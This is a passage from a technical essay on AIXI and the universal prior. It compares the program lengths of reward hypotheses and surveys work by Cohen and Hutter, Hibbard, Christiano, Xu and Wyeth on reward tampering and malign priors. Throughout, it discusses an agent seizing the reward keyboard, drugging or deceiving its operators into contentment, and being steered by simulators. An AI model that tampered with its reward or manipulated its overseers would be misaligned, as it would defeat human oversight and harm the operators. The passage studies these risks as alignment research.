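For work like translation, where only people can say what counts as success, the better candidate is a program that refers to the people. Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe one in an informal appendix to *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. They compare two world-models that both carry out the agent's actions in a very faithful model of the real world. In the first, reward is whatever number someone enters at a certain keyboard in the modeled Oxford, or a simple function of what a camera there records. In the second, reward is how satisfied the modeled operators are with the agent's behavior. They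 call the second model "more benign" (not in the technical sense used in papers on boxed agents) and write that it "might also have meaningful posterior weight". They are more confident about the keyboard model, which they write "would gain significant posterior weight".

Both models contain $W$, so they differ in what they add to it. The keyboard model adds a locator for the keyboard, whose keys already have numbers on them. The benign model has to specify which of the simulated people are the operators, which state of their brains counts as satisfaction with the agent in particular, and how to convert that satisfaction into a reward.

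A benign program may not need a full theory of satisfaction. To predict the key press, a program that simulates the operator in detail must already compute the judgement that leads to it. A benign program could start with the locator for the keyboard and add an instruction to step back from the key to the brain state that normally determines which key she presses. It would then be longer only by the length of that instruction. Whether a short instruction can do this depends on how cleanly a brain separates the judgement from its other activity, which nobody knows.

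The untouched-operator hypothesis also requires something slightly different from satisfaction. If the agent seizes the keyboard and the operators are horrified, their satisfaction is low and the benign model predicts little reward. But if the agent drugs them into contentment, or deceives them about what it has done, the model predicts high reward. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) concedes that his own 2001 proposal has this flaw. He had suggested that AI should learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and that this happiness should reinforce the AI's behavior. He later accepted that such a system might alter people so that they express more happiness. Tying reward to satisfaction moves the target of tampering from the keyboard to the people. In the terms used here, a hypothesis that does this is a mechanism hypothesis whose mechanism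 is a brain state.

To become an untouched-operator hypothesis, the program has to compute how the operators would have reacted without the interference. It could add an exception for interference, or it could run the world twice. The first run includes everything the agent does and supplies the observations. The second lets the agent affect the world only through its translations and supplies the reward. The universal prior depends on program length, not running time, and using the same code for $W$ twice adds almost nothing to the program's length. The program can reuse the same random events as well. It does need a filter that separates translations from everything else, but this filter might be shorter than a definition of interference.

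But suppose the agent also sends the operator a polite note about a delay, which improves her mood. If the filter blocks the note, the operator in the second run is in a worse mood than the real one, and the program mispredicts ordinary rewards. If the filter lets notes through, it lets threats through too. A filter that passes every harmless influence and blocks every harmful one amounts to the check for interference. The two-run program may still be a little shorter than the exception program, but it also has to include that check.

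If a program does bear that cost, ordinary experience can't count against it. The proof of the main safety theorem in Cohen and Hutter shows why. They take the true world-model $\mu$ and any event $E$ that has not yet happened, and define a second model $\mu_E$, which matches $\mu$ exactly until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. For every history $h$ in which $E$ has not happened,

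$$\frac{w(\mu_E \mid h)}{w(\mu \mid h)} = \frac{w(\mu_E)}{w(\mu)}$$

The ratio stays at its prior value, as it did for the key program and its variant with a clause against pressing keys. If $E$ is the agent's first act of interference, the result also applies to a model that switches to the untouched operator's reward at $E$. The true model is unlikely ever to lose most of its initial weight, so a model that keeps a fixed ratio to it is equally unlikely to do so before the agent interferes with the equipment or the operators.

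The protection requires an exact match. Slips of the finger and stuck keys can count as evidence against a model based on the operator's satisfaction, but not against the untouched-operator model, which already includes them.

The model $\mu_E$ checks for interference and outputs zero when it finds any, instead of computing a replacement reward, so it is probably shorter than a full untouched-operator program. It also discourages interference at least as strongly.

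Deliberate tampering would show which model is right, and Cohen and Hutter point out that an ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from trying it. They introduced the benign model to motivate a different agent, which judges each plan by its worst case among the likelier models. They call the argument for the benign model reassuring and the argument for the keyboard model worrying, and they recommend taking the worrying argument more seriously and demanding more rigor from the reassuring one. They say "might" in their claim about the benign model's weight, and they don't support the claim with a calculation of program length.

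### What Hutter has said about AIXI

That appendix is the closest Hutter has come to giving some weight to a hypothesis tied to the intended task. People also cite him for the more general view that AIXI would not tamper with its reward, but his remarks support that view less than they may seem to.

Hibbard traces the discussion to pages 238 and 239 of Hutter's 2005 book on universal artificial intelligence, where Hutter raises the possibility that AIXI, or any advanced AI that gets its reward from humans, may manipulate or threaten them to get more. A passage that circulates online fits this description and also covers the case where there are no people to manipulate. AIXI might then hack directly into its reward feedback, but Hutter expected it to resist because hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long run. He compared this to most people's avoidance of hard drugs.

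Hutter's 2012 answer, "likely no", has the same basis, but he gave it for a particular case: a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, whose reward combined its own well-being, such as its battery level, with rewards from teachers. He cited Ring and Orseau's paper on the delusion box as a reason for doubt, and thought that many answers about AIXI's behavior would probably depend on its upbringing. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he again asks whether AIXI would manipulate or threaten its teachers, and counts most such questions as open.

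Eight years later, the doubt had become the main view. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, which Hutter co-wrote, states that people cannot make AIXI solve arbitrary tasks because of its "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking", and cites the same paper by Ring and Orseau. In a more recent talk, transcribed in condensed form on the forum page *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*, he lists tampering with rewards or observations among the ways an agent can fail. A commenter there reports that Hutter also mentioned a theorem that an unconstrained agent would inevitably tamper, and invited students to prove or disprove his conjecture that it would go on preserving itself and acquiring resources. The condensed transcript includes neither, so this part is hearsay, though it fits the papers he was co-writing by then.

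None of these remarks compares program lengths. The early "likely no" even assumes that AIXI would expect hacking to work, just as an agent that refuses a drug because it would be fatal already believes the drug would feel good. Hutter's optimism was about the total reward from hacking, and is not evidence that AIXI would give much weight to an intended-task or untouched-operator hypothesis.

### Simplicity and what people want

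The main argument against these hypotheses is that a complete simulation of a person may not provide a short description of what that person wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies an observer who tries to infer a person's goals from their behavior. It describes the person by a reward function $R$, which represents what they want, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behavior and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The result is a policy $\pi$, which specifies what the person does in every situation, so $p(R) = \pi$.

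They assume that the observer already knows $\pi$ perfectly, and so has nothing more to learn from watching. Many combinations of planner and reward function still produce the same policy. The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest combination, and their main result is that this doesn't work, because some absurd combinations are about as simple as any. Applied to the operator who grades translations, three of them are:

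- $(p_\pi, 0)$: she wants nothing at all, and her planner carries out her policy regardless.
- $(p_g, R_\pi)$: she is perfectly rational, and all she wants is to do exactly what she does. Here $R_\pi$ gives 1 for the action her policy prescribes and 0 for any other, and $p_g$ picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$: she wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and always picks the worst action for that purpose.

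A program can recover $\pi$ from any pair that fits her behavior by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes only one more instruction. The shortest program for $\pi$ therefore can't be much longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits. Each absurd pair takes only a few more instructions to build from $\pi$, so all three are within some small number of bits, $c$, of the shortest pair that fits.

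The size of $c$ depends on the programming language. A language could encode the true pair as "0" and give every other pair an enormously long description, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which these conversions are short. They also prove that reversing the sign of both components changes the length by at most $c$, so an operator who wants bad translations and systematically fails to get them has about as short a description as one who wants good translations and mostly succeeds.

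The further claim that the true pair is considerably longer than the absurd ones is only a conjecture. One piece of evidence is that the true pair must specify how biased a person is in every situation, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People's judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures and within one person over time, so any particular answer seems to contain information that the behavior alone does not. And people have thought about human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for extracting it.

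A good reply to this conjecture is that the absurd pairs all contain $\pi$, so any program for them has to generate $\pi$, and the shortest way to do that may be to compute $p(R)$ with the person's real planner and real wants. The true pair would then have the shortest program of all, and the absurd pairs would have slightly longer ones because they are built on top of it. The proofs are compatible with this. The true pair's great complexity doesn't refute the reply, because human behavior is very complex too and only the relative lengths of their shortest programs matter.

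According to the reply, the original argument would also imply that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of physics, a conclusion few people accept. In physics, one can construct absurd explanations nearly as short as the true one, such as an empty initial state with a law specifying exactly which events follow.

The reply shows that the conjecture is unproved and that the size of $c$ matters. Under the universal prior, even a few bits make a difference, so two explanations of "comparable" length can have very different weights. But the theorem about reversed signs is symmetric, so it doesn't establish which version is shorter. The conjecture also has a decent defence. The true pair determines both the person's behavior and a map of their mistakes, and a program for both must be longer than a program for the behavior alone unless some simple rule derives the map from the behavior. Deriving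 the map would be easy if brains stored wants in one place and plans in another. They may well not, and then the shortest program for someone's behavior would not contain the true pair.

For AIXI, this mostly counts against hypotheses on which reward follows what the designers really want. Even given $W$, such a program has to distinguish their wants from their mistakes, which could take many extra bits. The problem is much smaller for the untouched-operator hypothesis, which needs only the operator's policy. That hypothesis has to predict which key she would press, biases included, but not whether the press was a mistake. A task like chess is unaffected, because the rule for checkmate doesn't refer to anyone's preferences.

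The purposes differ as well. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* explains that we assign preferences to people to find out what would satisfy them, not to predict them better, whereas AIXI only predicts observations and rewards. The absurd pairs make the same predictions about everything the operator would ever do, so no observation of her behavior could distinguish them. But the mechanism and untouched-operator hypotheses predict different rewards if the agent presses the key itself.

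The result applies more directly to an agent that treats reward as evidence about a goal, because such an agent is trying to infer the operator's preferences from her behavior, in this case her key presses. It could settle on the second absurd explanation, that she wants only to do exactly what she does. This explanation resembles the idea that sending the reward was what pleased her, but it implies that she gets everything she wants whatever happens. An agent trying to please her would therefore have no reason to seize the keyboard or to translate well.

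## The case that the universal prior favours neither

Almost every hypothesis compared so far lets the agent's actions change the world. A program that contains $W$, the detailed simulation of the world, also needs an instruction that feeds each action into the simulation at the right place. The earlier comparisons left out the length of this instruction. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2011 that it could be long enough for much stranger hypotheses to receive more weight under the prior.

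### A model that ignores the agent

Christiano's *AIXI and Existential Despair* (2011) describes an agent that runs an approximation of AIXI on a physical computer. The computer sits in an indestructible box with two wires, one for incoming observations and rewards and one for outgoing actions. The agent can infer the universe's laws and initial state, both of which have short descriptions. Christiano first pretends that the agent can carry out Solomonoff's method perfectly, then compares two programs that fit its experience.

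- **Model 1** simulates the universe, sets the outgoing wire to match the agent's chosen actions, and outputs what arrives on the incoming wire.
- **Model 2** simulates the universe and outputs what arrives on the incoming wire, without using the agent's actions at all.

The simulated universe contains the agent's own computer, so in Model 2 ordinary physics already puts the right signals on the outgoing wire. Model 1 also has to specify which wire to override, when, and with what voltages. Christiano supposes, for illustration, that this takes 10,000 extra bits, and thinks even that is optimistic. Model 2 would then start with $2^{10{,}000}$ times the weight of Model 1, and because both models predict perfectly, no observation could reduce its lead.

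One commenter pointed out that Model 2 has to locate the incoming wire, and that a program that has located one wire may need fewer bits to locate the other. Christiano agreed that this makes the difference substantially smaller, but thought that enough would remain. A difference of 100 bits would favor Model 2 by about $10^{30}$ to 1.

The two models disagree only about actions the agent does not take. Suppose the translation agent is considering whether to press key 1 with a robot arm. In Model 1, the command travels down the outgoing wire, the arm moves, and a 1 arrives. In Model 2, physics delivers the same reward whichever command the agent picks. Model 2 places the source of reward in the memory cell, as a mechanism hypothesis does, but gives the agent no way to change what the cell contains.

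### Arbitrary triggers

An agent that was almost certain of Model 2 would still have to choose its actions, and Model 2 would not affect the choice. Let $w_i$ be the weight of Model $i$, and let $V_i(a)$ be the total reward that it predicts if the agent takes action $a$. Since $V_2$ is the same for every action, it disappears when the agent compares action $a$ with action $b$:

$$Q(a) - Q(b) = w_1\,[V_1(a) - V_1(b)] + w_3\,[V_3(a) - V_3(b)] + \cdots$$

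If Model 1 were the only other candidate, the agent would act exactly as if Model 1 were true, however unlikely it thought Model 1 was. Christiano objects that there are many other candidates. His Model 3 is Model 2 with one extra rule, which gives the agent a large reward on the next step if it ever outputs the sequence 0011011000111010100.

That sequence is 19 bits long. Suppose the whole rule takes 100 bits and Model 1's wiring takes 10,000. Model 3 then has $2^{9{,}900}$ times the weight of Model 1, and the agent will strongly favour outputting the sequence. When no reward follows, Model 3 is ruled out, but another model with a different sequence takes its place. The agent could try every 19-bit sequence in a little over half a million bits of output. It could never try all $2^{100}$ sequences of 100 bits, and a rule containing one of those could still be thousands of bits shorter than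 Model 1's wiring.

Christiano calls Model 3 an intentionally silly example and does not expect the agent to go through sequences in order. He expects the agent's behavior to depend on a great many such models and to be more or less arbitrary. Such an agent would have no consistent reason either to translate well or to seize the keyboard.

### What the wiring costs each hypothesis

The argument adds a term to the length of a mechanism hypothesis, which needs one locator for the place where reward comes out of the simulated world and another for the place where actions go in:

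$$\ell(\text{mechanism}) = \ell(W) + \ell(\text{reward locator}) + \ell(\text{action locator})$$

Cohen and Hutter reach a similar conclusion about wiring in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, a paper on systems that learn to predict what a person would do. They explain that even a perfect simulation of Earth that includes the agent contains only the actions the agent really takes. To compare alternative actions, a world-model needs a rule for changing the state of one particular computer to match the action being considered. The simulated physics does not supply this rule, so including it always adds complexity.

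They use this point against the fear that a goal-directed subroutine inside such a predictor would try to take over the outside world. The subroutine has only seen its choices affect the predictor's own computation. A model that includes only those effects fits everything the subroutine has seen, and is shorter than one in which its choices also affect Earth. This shorter model resembles the chess program that contains no electronics. Unlike Model 2, it gives sensible guidance, because the subroutine's choices still matter within the computation.

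The untouched-operator hypothesis also needs an action locator, because the translations have to reach the simulated operator. An intended-task hypothesis might not need one. A program could predict observations as Model 2 does, letting physics produce the agent's actions, and compute reward by applying a task rule directly to the action. This is Model 3 with a good translation in place of the arbitrary sequence. It would be shorter than the mechanism program if the task rule were shorter than the two locators together, which is plausible for a game with simple rules. A rule for translation quality is probably too long, because it would have to encode much of two languages.

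### Free actions and canceling models

Cole Wyeth, who researches the theory of AIXI, replied in the comments on *AIXI and Existential Despair* that AIXI does not work as Christiano describes, because its world-models receive the actions as input and so a program is not penalized for failing to explain them. In January 2025 Wyeth made the stronger claim that, as long as the actions AIXI sees its equipment carry out match its own record of what it chose, the record explains them more simply than any physical account could.

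Another commenter's example shows when free actions help. Suppose the agent is connected to a station that sends back whatever it receives. "The station repeats my output" is a very short program, while a program that ignores the output has to produce the same complicated sequence some other way. Christiano answered that a simulation of the universe includes the agent, so it produces the sequence without making the program longer.

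This answer works for an approximation of AIXI, which is a computer program running inside the world, but not for AIXI itself. No program computes AIXI's choices in general, so $W$ cannot be relied on to contain them, and Model 2 has to guess what AIXI sent over the wire. Suppose each day's translations include 100 bits that the rest of the program cannot predict, and the operator's later messages reveal them. Model 2 then loses 100 bits a day to Model 1, so its 10,000-bit lead lasts 100 days.

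Any odd trigger must then be added to Model 1, which makes the resulting program longer than Model 1. The intended-task program that used Model 2's observations also fails, because it mispredicts the operator's messages. The remaining programs that contain $W$ all need an action locator. They can use the same one, because the simulated physics determines a signal's effect once it enters the simulation, whether it carries a translation or an attack on the computer. For AIXI itself, the added program length from wiring therefore mostly cancels. Christiano said in the thread that AIXI works fine in the setting it was meant for, and that his concern was with powerful versions inside the universe.

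For those versions, the question is whether models like Model 3 cancel. Wyeth wrote that AIXI would ignore the possibility that the environment computes its actions, because this drops out of the expected reward. That is correct for Model 2, and Christiano's argument depends on it. Models with triggers don't drop out individually, but another commenter suggested that they cancel in pairs. For each model that adds some amount of reward after a given sequence, another subtracts the same amount. The two are apparently equally complex, and they fit the agent's history equally well.

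Christiano's post had already called such a cancellation possible but "outlandishly unlikely". A rough calculation supports this view, provided that the wiring takes many bits to specify. Suppose the models that promise a bonus have $2^{9{,}900}$ times the weight of Model 1, and the models that threaten a penalty have one part in a billion less. The difference still outweighs Model 1 by a factor of about $2^{9{,}870}$. Rewards also have an upper limit, so an agent that already receives close to the maximum can lose more from a penalty than it can gain from a bonus.

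Another suggestion was to exclude every program that ignores the agent's actions, since those programs never affect a decision. Christiano replied that this would not help, because Model 3 responds to the agent's actions and is only slightly longer than Model 2.

Christiano described one way an approximation might avoid favouring Model 2. A computer cannot run a complete simulation of a universe that contains it, so the agent can check only a few of Model 2's predictions about the outgoing wire. Model 1 copies the agent's outputs to the wire, which is easy to check. If the agent treats each unchecked bit as a coin toss, 10,000 such bits erase Model 2's lead. Christiano didn't think a designer should count on this, because a sensible reasoner gives some fixed probability to a physical theory being exactly right, even if it can't compute all the theory's consequences. He also argued that an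 agent that can watch its own hardware sees the causes of its outputs, which leaves little for Model 1 to explain. Wyeth was more optimistic. He had built an approximate agent that predicts its own actions along with its observations, and reported that it seemed to work okay.

### Intelligent beings inside a program

In 2016 Christiano proposed another way for a hypothesis of neither kind to win. Suppose a short program computes a universe in which intelligent life evolves, and takes its output from some spot in that universe. If the inhabitants gain control of the spot, they decide what the program predicts. They might output an accurate copy of some agent's observations and rewards for years, and then change the copy when this would lead the agent to do something they want.

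Under such a hypothesis, whoever runs the simulation sets the reward. The translation agent would get a 1 for each good translation because the simulators were copying its world faithfully. If it pressed the key itself, they could send the 1 that the real equipment would have produced, a long run of zeros, or a reward for something unrelated to keys or translations. Nothing in the agent's honest history would show which they would do.

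Mark Xu (2020) develops this argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. He first argues that the shortest way to write a program may be indirect. He imagines a version of the programming language Python in which every letter of a command has to appear ten times in a row. Ordinary Python has a command that runs any text given to it as a program, so the shortest version of almost every program in the new language would write that one command with repeated letters and give it the rest as ordinary Python text. Any safety feature of the new language would then be useless, because nearly all programs would bypass it. Similarly, the shortest way to specify our universe could be to specify a simple universe whose inhabitants simulate ours.

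Xu estimates the length of the detour using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Enthusiasts have written the rules in as few as 6 bytes, depending on the language. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a rule that reads one cell at long intervals. The total is 16 bytes, and he gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.

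The figure for the starting pattern is a guess, and Xu says he is no expert. He cites a 10-cell pattern that grows forever and a 12-cell pattern, in a related game, that copies itself, but neither comes close to intelligence. The 16 bytes also specify only a universe with inhabitants. To predict the translation agent's data, the program must also pick out that agent from everything the inhabitants might choose to copy. Xu estimates that singling out an important decision of this kind takes a million bytes or more. He treats this as room to describe a universe whose inhabitants would care about that decision, but a program without inhabitants must supply the same information, so the figure does not favor either side.

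The inhabitants' ability to choose their targets might save some of this length. There are many universal priors, one for each universal machine, and the inhabitants would concentrate on agents whose prior happens to favor their own universe. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion qualify, and that one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence. Ignoring everything else would then be worth about 30 to 40 bits. (A prior can also cause trouble with no inhabitants involved: as Leike and Hutter showed, an adversarial choice of universal machine can make AIXI misbehave drastically.)

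A program that predicts correctly and then switches to something else normally has to contain the switch, which makes it longer, as with the clause against pressing keys. Xu's best point is that if simulated beings decide to deviate, the program doesn't have to contain the switch, because their decision follows from the physics and the starting state. Such behavior still requires a somewhat longer program. If only one civilization in a thousand would deviate, the program needs about ten more bits to specify one that would.

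In a 2019 discussion of Cohen's *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the cryptographer Wei Dai made a related point about the agent Cohen had designed. Cohen's design penalized slow programs, and an exact physical simulation of the operator might take far too long on an ordinary computer. A fast method for predicting a person might exist but take many bits to write down. Dai suggested that it could take fewer bits to pick out an alien intelligence with a reason to invent the method. He compared this to controlling a robot stranded on a planet without technology. The shortest program that gets the robot to another star is probably a general intelligence, not a list of solutions to every problem on the way.

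Cohen replied that any good general method the aliens used would have a short description of its own, so a program could contain the method and leave out the aliens. Dai answered that the aliens would instead study worlds that they could take over and that were worth the effort, and that this might require the equivalent of our physics, chemistry and neuroscience. Cohen conceded that Dai might be "more or less right", and from then on relied mainly on the penalty for computation.

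Most of this literature is about passive prediction, but AIXI's world-models also take actions as input. The aliens therefore need a place in their universe where the agent's actions arrive, as Dai noted in passing. The program has to specify that place, and the aliens have to find it, recognize the incoming bits as an agent's actions, and connect them to their simulation of the office. A program without such an input would be another Model 2 and would have no effect on the agent's choices. The Game of Life estimate includes an output rule but no input rule.

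### Leaving the beings out

Cohen and Hutter generalize Cohen's reply. Suppose that the beings choose what to copy by sampling from some distribution over important worlds that they could exploit. Another program could sample from that distribution directly. Their lengths are roughly

$$\ell(\text{beings}) = \ell(\text{universe}) + \ell(\text{channel}) + \ell(\text{choice}) + \ell(\text{target})$$

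$$\ell(\text{direct}) = \ell(\text{distribution}) + \ell(\text{target})$$

Here "choice" is the program length needed to specify beings that would do this, and "target" is the length needed to pick out one agent's data from the distribution. The target term is the same in both programs. Cohen and Hutter say Christiano went wrong here because he based the intuition for his argument on the great length needed to specify where in the universe a camera or sensor is. The beings have to find the same sensor among all those they might copy, so this length gives them no advantage.

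Cohen and Hutter say that a definition of "important and exploitable" is much shorter than a program for a universe whose inhabitants would work it out for themselves, but they do not write the definition down or estimate its length. The definition would probably have to be written in terms of physics, like the definition of interference that made the untouched-operator program long, while the simulated beings would get it from their own understanding. Cohen and Hutter's rebuttal removes the simulated beings' largest apparent advantage, but it doesn't establish which program is shorter.

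Their doubts about the "choice" term seem stronger. The scheme takes a lot of resources, its benefit is abstract, and the beings would never find out whether it had worked. Intelligence alone doesn't lead anyone to attempt it, so the program has to specify beings who don't mind these drawbacks.

Cohen and Hutter add, as a reason to reject the argument, that if the program with the beings really were the simpler one, people should believe the same about their own lives. David Matolcsi uses this connection differently in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*. He thinks the argument depends little on the part about Solomonoff induction, and that a more general argument about simulations can replace that part. If so, agents with quite different priors could face the same problem.

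### Pointing to a predictor

Wyeth used to reject Christiano's 2016 argument because he thought that the universal prior is the correct way to reason, so if it gave weight to being in a simulation, people should too. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, partly withdraws this objection after conversations with other researchers. The universal prior does not assume that a computer or a brain is making the predictions. Under the prior, the data could come from the inside of a star or a random dust cloud, so a program needs extra bits to specify that they come from a robot's sensors. Simulators who want to influence decisions would copy only the data of decision-makers, so the simulation hypothesis provides some of this information without extra bits.

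Wei Dai had put the comparison to Wyeth in terms of length. Suppose that our universe and the simulators' universe have the same laws of physics $P$ but different initial conditions, $I_{\text{ours}}$ and $I_{\text{theirs}}$. The two lengths are then approximately

$$K(P) + K(I_{\text{ours}} \mid P) + K(\text{pointer to our planet})$$

$$K(P) + K(I_{\text{theirs}} \mid P) + K(\text{pointer to the simulation})$$

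where $K(I \mid P)$ is the length needed for the initial conditions once the laws are known. The simulators and their machines do not appear in the second line, because they develop from the initial conditions. Dai thought the two totals would be nearly equal, and that simulations would dominate because the simulators could run a trillion of them. A trillion copies is worth about 40 bits, but only if each copy is as easy to point to as the original. If a program has to spend 40 bits to say which copy it means, the advantage disappears.

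Wyeth reduces the problem to whether describing the simulators' physics takes more bits than pointing to the particular predictor on our planet. He doesn't know, but thinks the pointer can't take many more bits, because the simulators' physics already produces intelligent life and so offers a short way to describe it. He compares the argument to one for intelligent design, in which a thinking being should be surprised not to be a rock, and should therefore suspect that another thinking being made it. He believes Solomonoff's method gives this reasoning more weight than people would, because it starts without the information that predictors are part of the world.

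Wyeth also lists what the argument requires. The simulators' universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life fairly early, since a pointer to a very late time may be long. Its inhabitants must care deeply about other mathematically possible universes, have enormous computing power, and perhaps coordinate with rivals who have the same plan. Our universe must be computable and preferably simple. The agent must be able to reason about what the simulators want, which would be hard for any real approximation. He guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

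One commenter on Wyeth's post suggested that an agent could refuse to be manipulated. If it never did what simulators wanted, they would have no reason to simulate it. Another replied that such hypotheses do not look like manipulation to the agent. They are its beliefs about what will happen, and it needs beliefs to choose anything. AIXI's formula supports this reply, since it weighs the rewards predicted by every surviving program and cannot disregard a program because of who is inside it.

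Experience should gradually weaken these hypotheses. Each time an important moment passes and nothing strange happens, the agent can rule out the programs in which the simulators would have stepped in. Wyeth argues that the moments short programs can single out eventually become rare, so the agent should learn that it isn't in a simulation of this kind. But he thinks this could take long enough for the fear to influence an agent for many years, especially around important decisions. A first attempt to take control of the keyboard would be one of those decisions, and years of uneventful translation would not rule out simulators who were waiting for it.

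## How many bits separate the hypotheses

The arguments so far turn on which of two programs is shorter, and almost none of them come with a number. Writing the program length as a sum shows which numbers they would need. A program that contains $W$, the detailed simulation of the world, also needs an action locator for the place where the agent's choices enter the simulation, and a rule that determines the reward:

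$$\ell(\text{hypothesis}) = \ell(W) + \ell(\text{action locator}) + \ell(\text{reward rule})$$

As before, each term counts only what the earlier parts of the program do not already supply.

When two hypotheses A and B differ only in their reward rules, the first two terms cancel, and the prior odds are

$$\frac{w(A)}{w(B)} = 2^{\,\ell(\text{rule}_B) - \ell(\text{rule}_A)}$$

*AIXI and Existential Despair* uses an illustrative figure of 10,000 bits in its wiring argument, which concerns the action locator. AIXI's surviving programs can share the same action locator, so the comparison depends on the last term.

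### The size of a locator

*A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2009) does a similar calculation for theories of physics. It argues that a theory of the whole universe predicts nothing for an observer until it includes where the observer is, so it adds the length of the program that generates the universe to the length of the program that extracts the observer's data from it. Its extreme example is the string made by writing the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on in order. A short program generates this string, which contains every finite pattern, including a complete record of our universe. But specifying where that record begins takes about as many bits as the record itself, so the theory is useless.

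Locators inside our universe are much shorter. Hutter estimates that picking out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed takes about 75 bits, the Earth from the planets 3 more, and one person from seven billion another 33. That makes 111 bits, although his method requires a program that can already recognize stars, planets and people in order to list them. Coordinates avoid this requirement, and specifying one cubic centimetre of the observable universe at one particular second takes roughly 350 bits. For comparison, Hutter guesses that a program for the known laws of physics would take about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, and that the shortest one might be a tenth as long.

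Every program that contains $W$ includes the same physics and can use the same route to the Earth, so neither the route nor the uncertainty about physics affects the dispute over reward. The operator's brain, her keyboard and the memory cell are probably all in one office. Once a program has located the office, choosing one cubic centimetre in a room of 50 cubic metres takes about 26 bits, and choosing one byte in a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory takes 34. A rule must also convert the contents of that location into a number, which is easy for a byte of memory but may be hard for a brain. Position therefore probably contributes only tens of bits to the difference between hypotheses. Any large difference would have to come from the instructions for reading the reward, or from definitions such as "good translation" and "interference".

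### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose the reward rule takes 60 bits if reward follows the key press, 75 if it follows the memory cell, and 110 if it follows success at the task. These figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic, and 110 bits is surely far too few to define success at translation.

The key hypothesis then has $2^{15}$, or 32,768, times the prior weight of the memory-cell hypothesis and $2^{50}$, or about a million billion, times that of the task hypothesis. If these were the only three candidates, the key hypothesis would have about 99.997 percent of the prior probability, and the memory-cell hypothesis would have nearly all of the rest.

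The result is very sensitive to the inputs. The 50-bit gap between the task and key hypotheses is equivalent to about six characters of ordinary text. If the task rule could be stated in 50 bits instead of 110, the task hypothesis would lead the key hypothesis by 1,024 to 1. The relative ranking of the key and memory cell hypotheses matters less, since both are mechanism hypotheses.

The untouched-operator hypothesis adds a check for interference and a replacement reward to the rule for the key press. If these additions take 80 bits, also an invented figure, the whole rule takes 140 bits, which is 30 more than the task hypothesis and 80 more than the key hypothesis.

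### What the operator's mistakes add

Experience can change this order even if the agent never tampers. Suppose the operator gives 1,000 ratings and presses the wrong key in 1 percent of them, in no pattern that the quality of the translations would reveal. A task rule that treats them as noise gives probability 0.99 to the correct rating and 0.01 to the wrong one. On average, each rating then costs it

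$$-0.99\log_2 0.99 \;-\; 0.01\log_2 0.01 \;\approx\; 0.081 \text{ bits}$$

compared with a model that predicts every rating with certainty. Over 1,000 ratings this comes to about 81 bits. A single mistake costs 6.6 bits, and each of the 990 correct ratings costs about 0.015, because the rule was not quite certain of those either.

Another way to handle errors is to attach a table of corrections to the theory, as Hutter describes. Listing which 10 of the 1,000 ratings were wrong takes about 78 bits, plus a few to say that there were ten, so the two methods need nearly the same number of bits. The noise method also needs about 5 bits to state the error rate. The totals below leave those bits out.

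Each total in the table is the length of a rule plus the number of bits needed to encode the mistakes, assuming that $W$ simulates the operator well enough to predict every mistake. A rule with a lower total has more weight after the 1,000 ratings.

| Reward follows | Rule length (invented) | Cost of mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key press | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Memory cell | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Task, with mistakes as noise | 110 | 81 | 191 |
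| Untouched operator | 140 | 0 | 140 |

The task hypothesis began 30 bits ahead of the untouched-operator hypothesis and is now 51 bits behind it. The gap between the key hypothesis and the untouched-operator hypothesis is still 80 bits, because both take the simulated operator's key press as the reward on every day without interference and so predict her slips equally well.

The assumption that $W$ predicts every mistake favors the key hypothesis. If her mistakes are too random for the simulation to predict, the key hypothesis loses the same 81 bits as the task hypothesis, so the mistakes give it no advantage.

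The key hypothesis can still gain on the task hypothesis if the mistakes leave traces in the agent's other observations. Suppose a camera shows the agent which key the operator presses. Every program has to predict the camera image, so they all lose probability when she unexpectedly presses the wrong key. The key hypothesis then predicts the reward correctly without losing any more. Under the task hypothesis, the wrong reward is a second, unrelated accident, so it loses another 6.6 bits. An apologetic message from the operator the next day has the same effect. In general, the key hypothesis gains as many bits as the agent's other observations reveal about the mistakes.

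A pattern that only partly predicts the mistakes can still shorten their description. If all ten mistakes fall in the last hour of the working day, which contains 100 of the ratings, a model that includes this pattern assigns probability 0.1 to a mistake during that hour and zero at other times. Encoding the mistakes then takes a total of 47 bits instead of 81. But the task rule could include the same pattern, and if describing it takes 15 bits, adding it is worthwhile because it saves 34. As more such patterns are added, the task rule gradually becomes a model of the operator, and a rule that reproduces all her mistakes is no longer a pure task rule.

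Mistakes therefore count against the pure task rule without favoring tampering as such. They shift weight towards programs that model the operator, and the lengths of the rules determine how much of it goes to programs that would reward a forged key press. Mistakes can still raise the weight of a mechanism hypothesis indirectly. Suppose the task had a 30-bit rule. The task hypothesis would begin with a billion times the weight of the key hypothesis, but it would lose that lead after about 370 ratings if the simulation predicted the mistakes. The key hypothesis would then have the most weight because it has the next shortest rule. However, a computer can score tasks with such short rules, like chess, almost without error. At one mistake in a thousand, the penalty falls to about 11 bits per 1,000 ratings.

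### The invariance theorem

All of these lengths depend on the universal machine. The invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin found independently in the 1960s, limits how much. For any two suitable machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that

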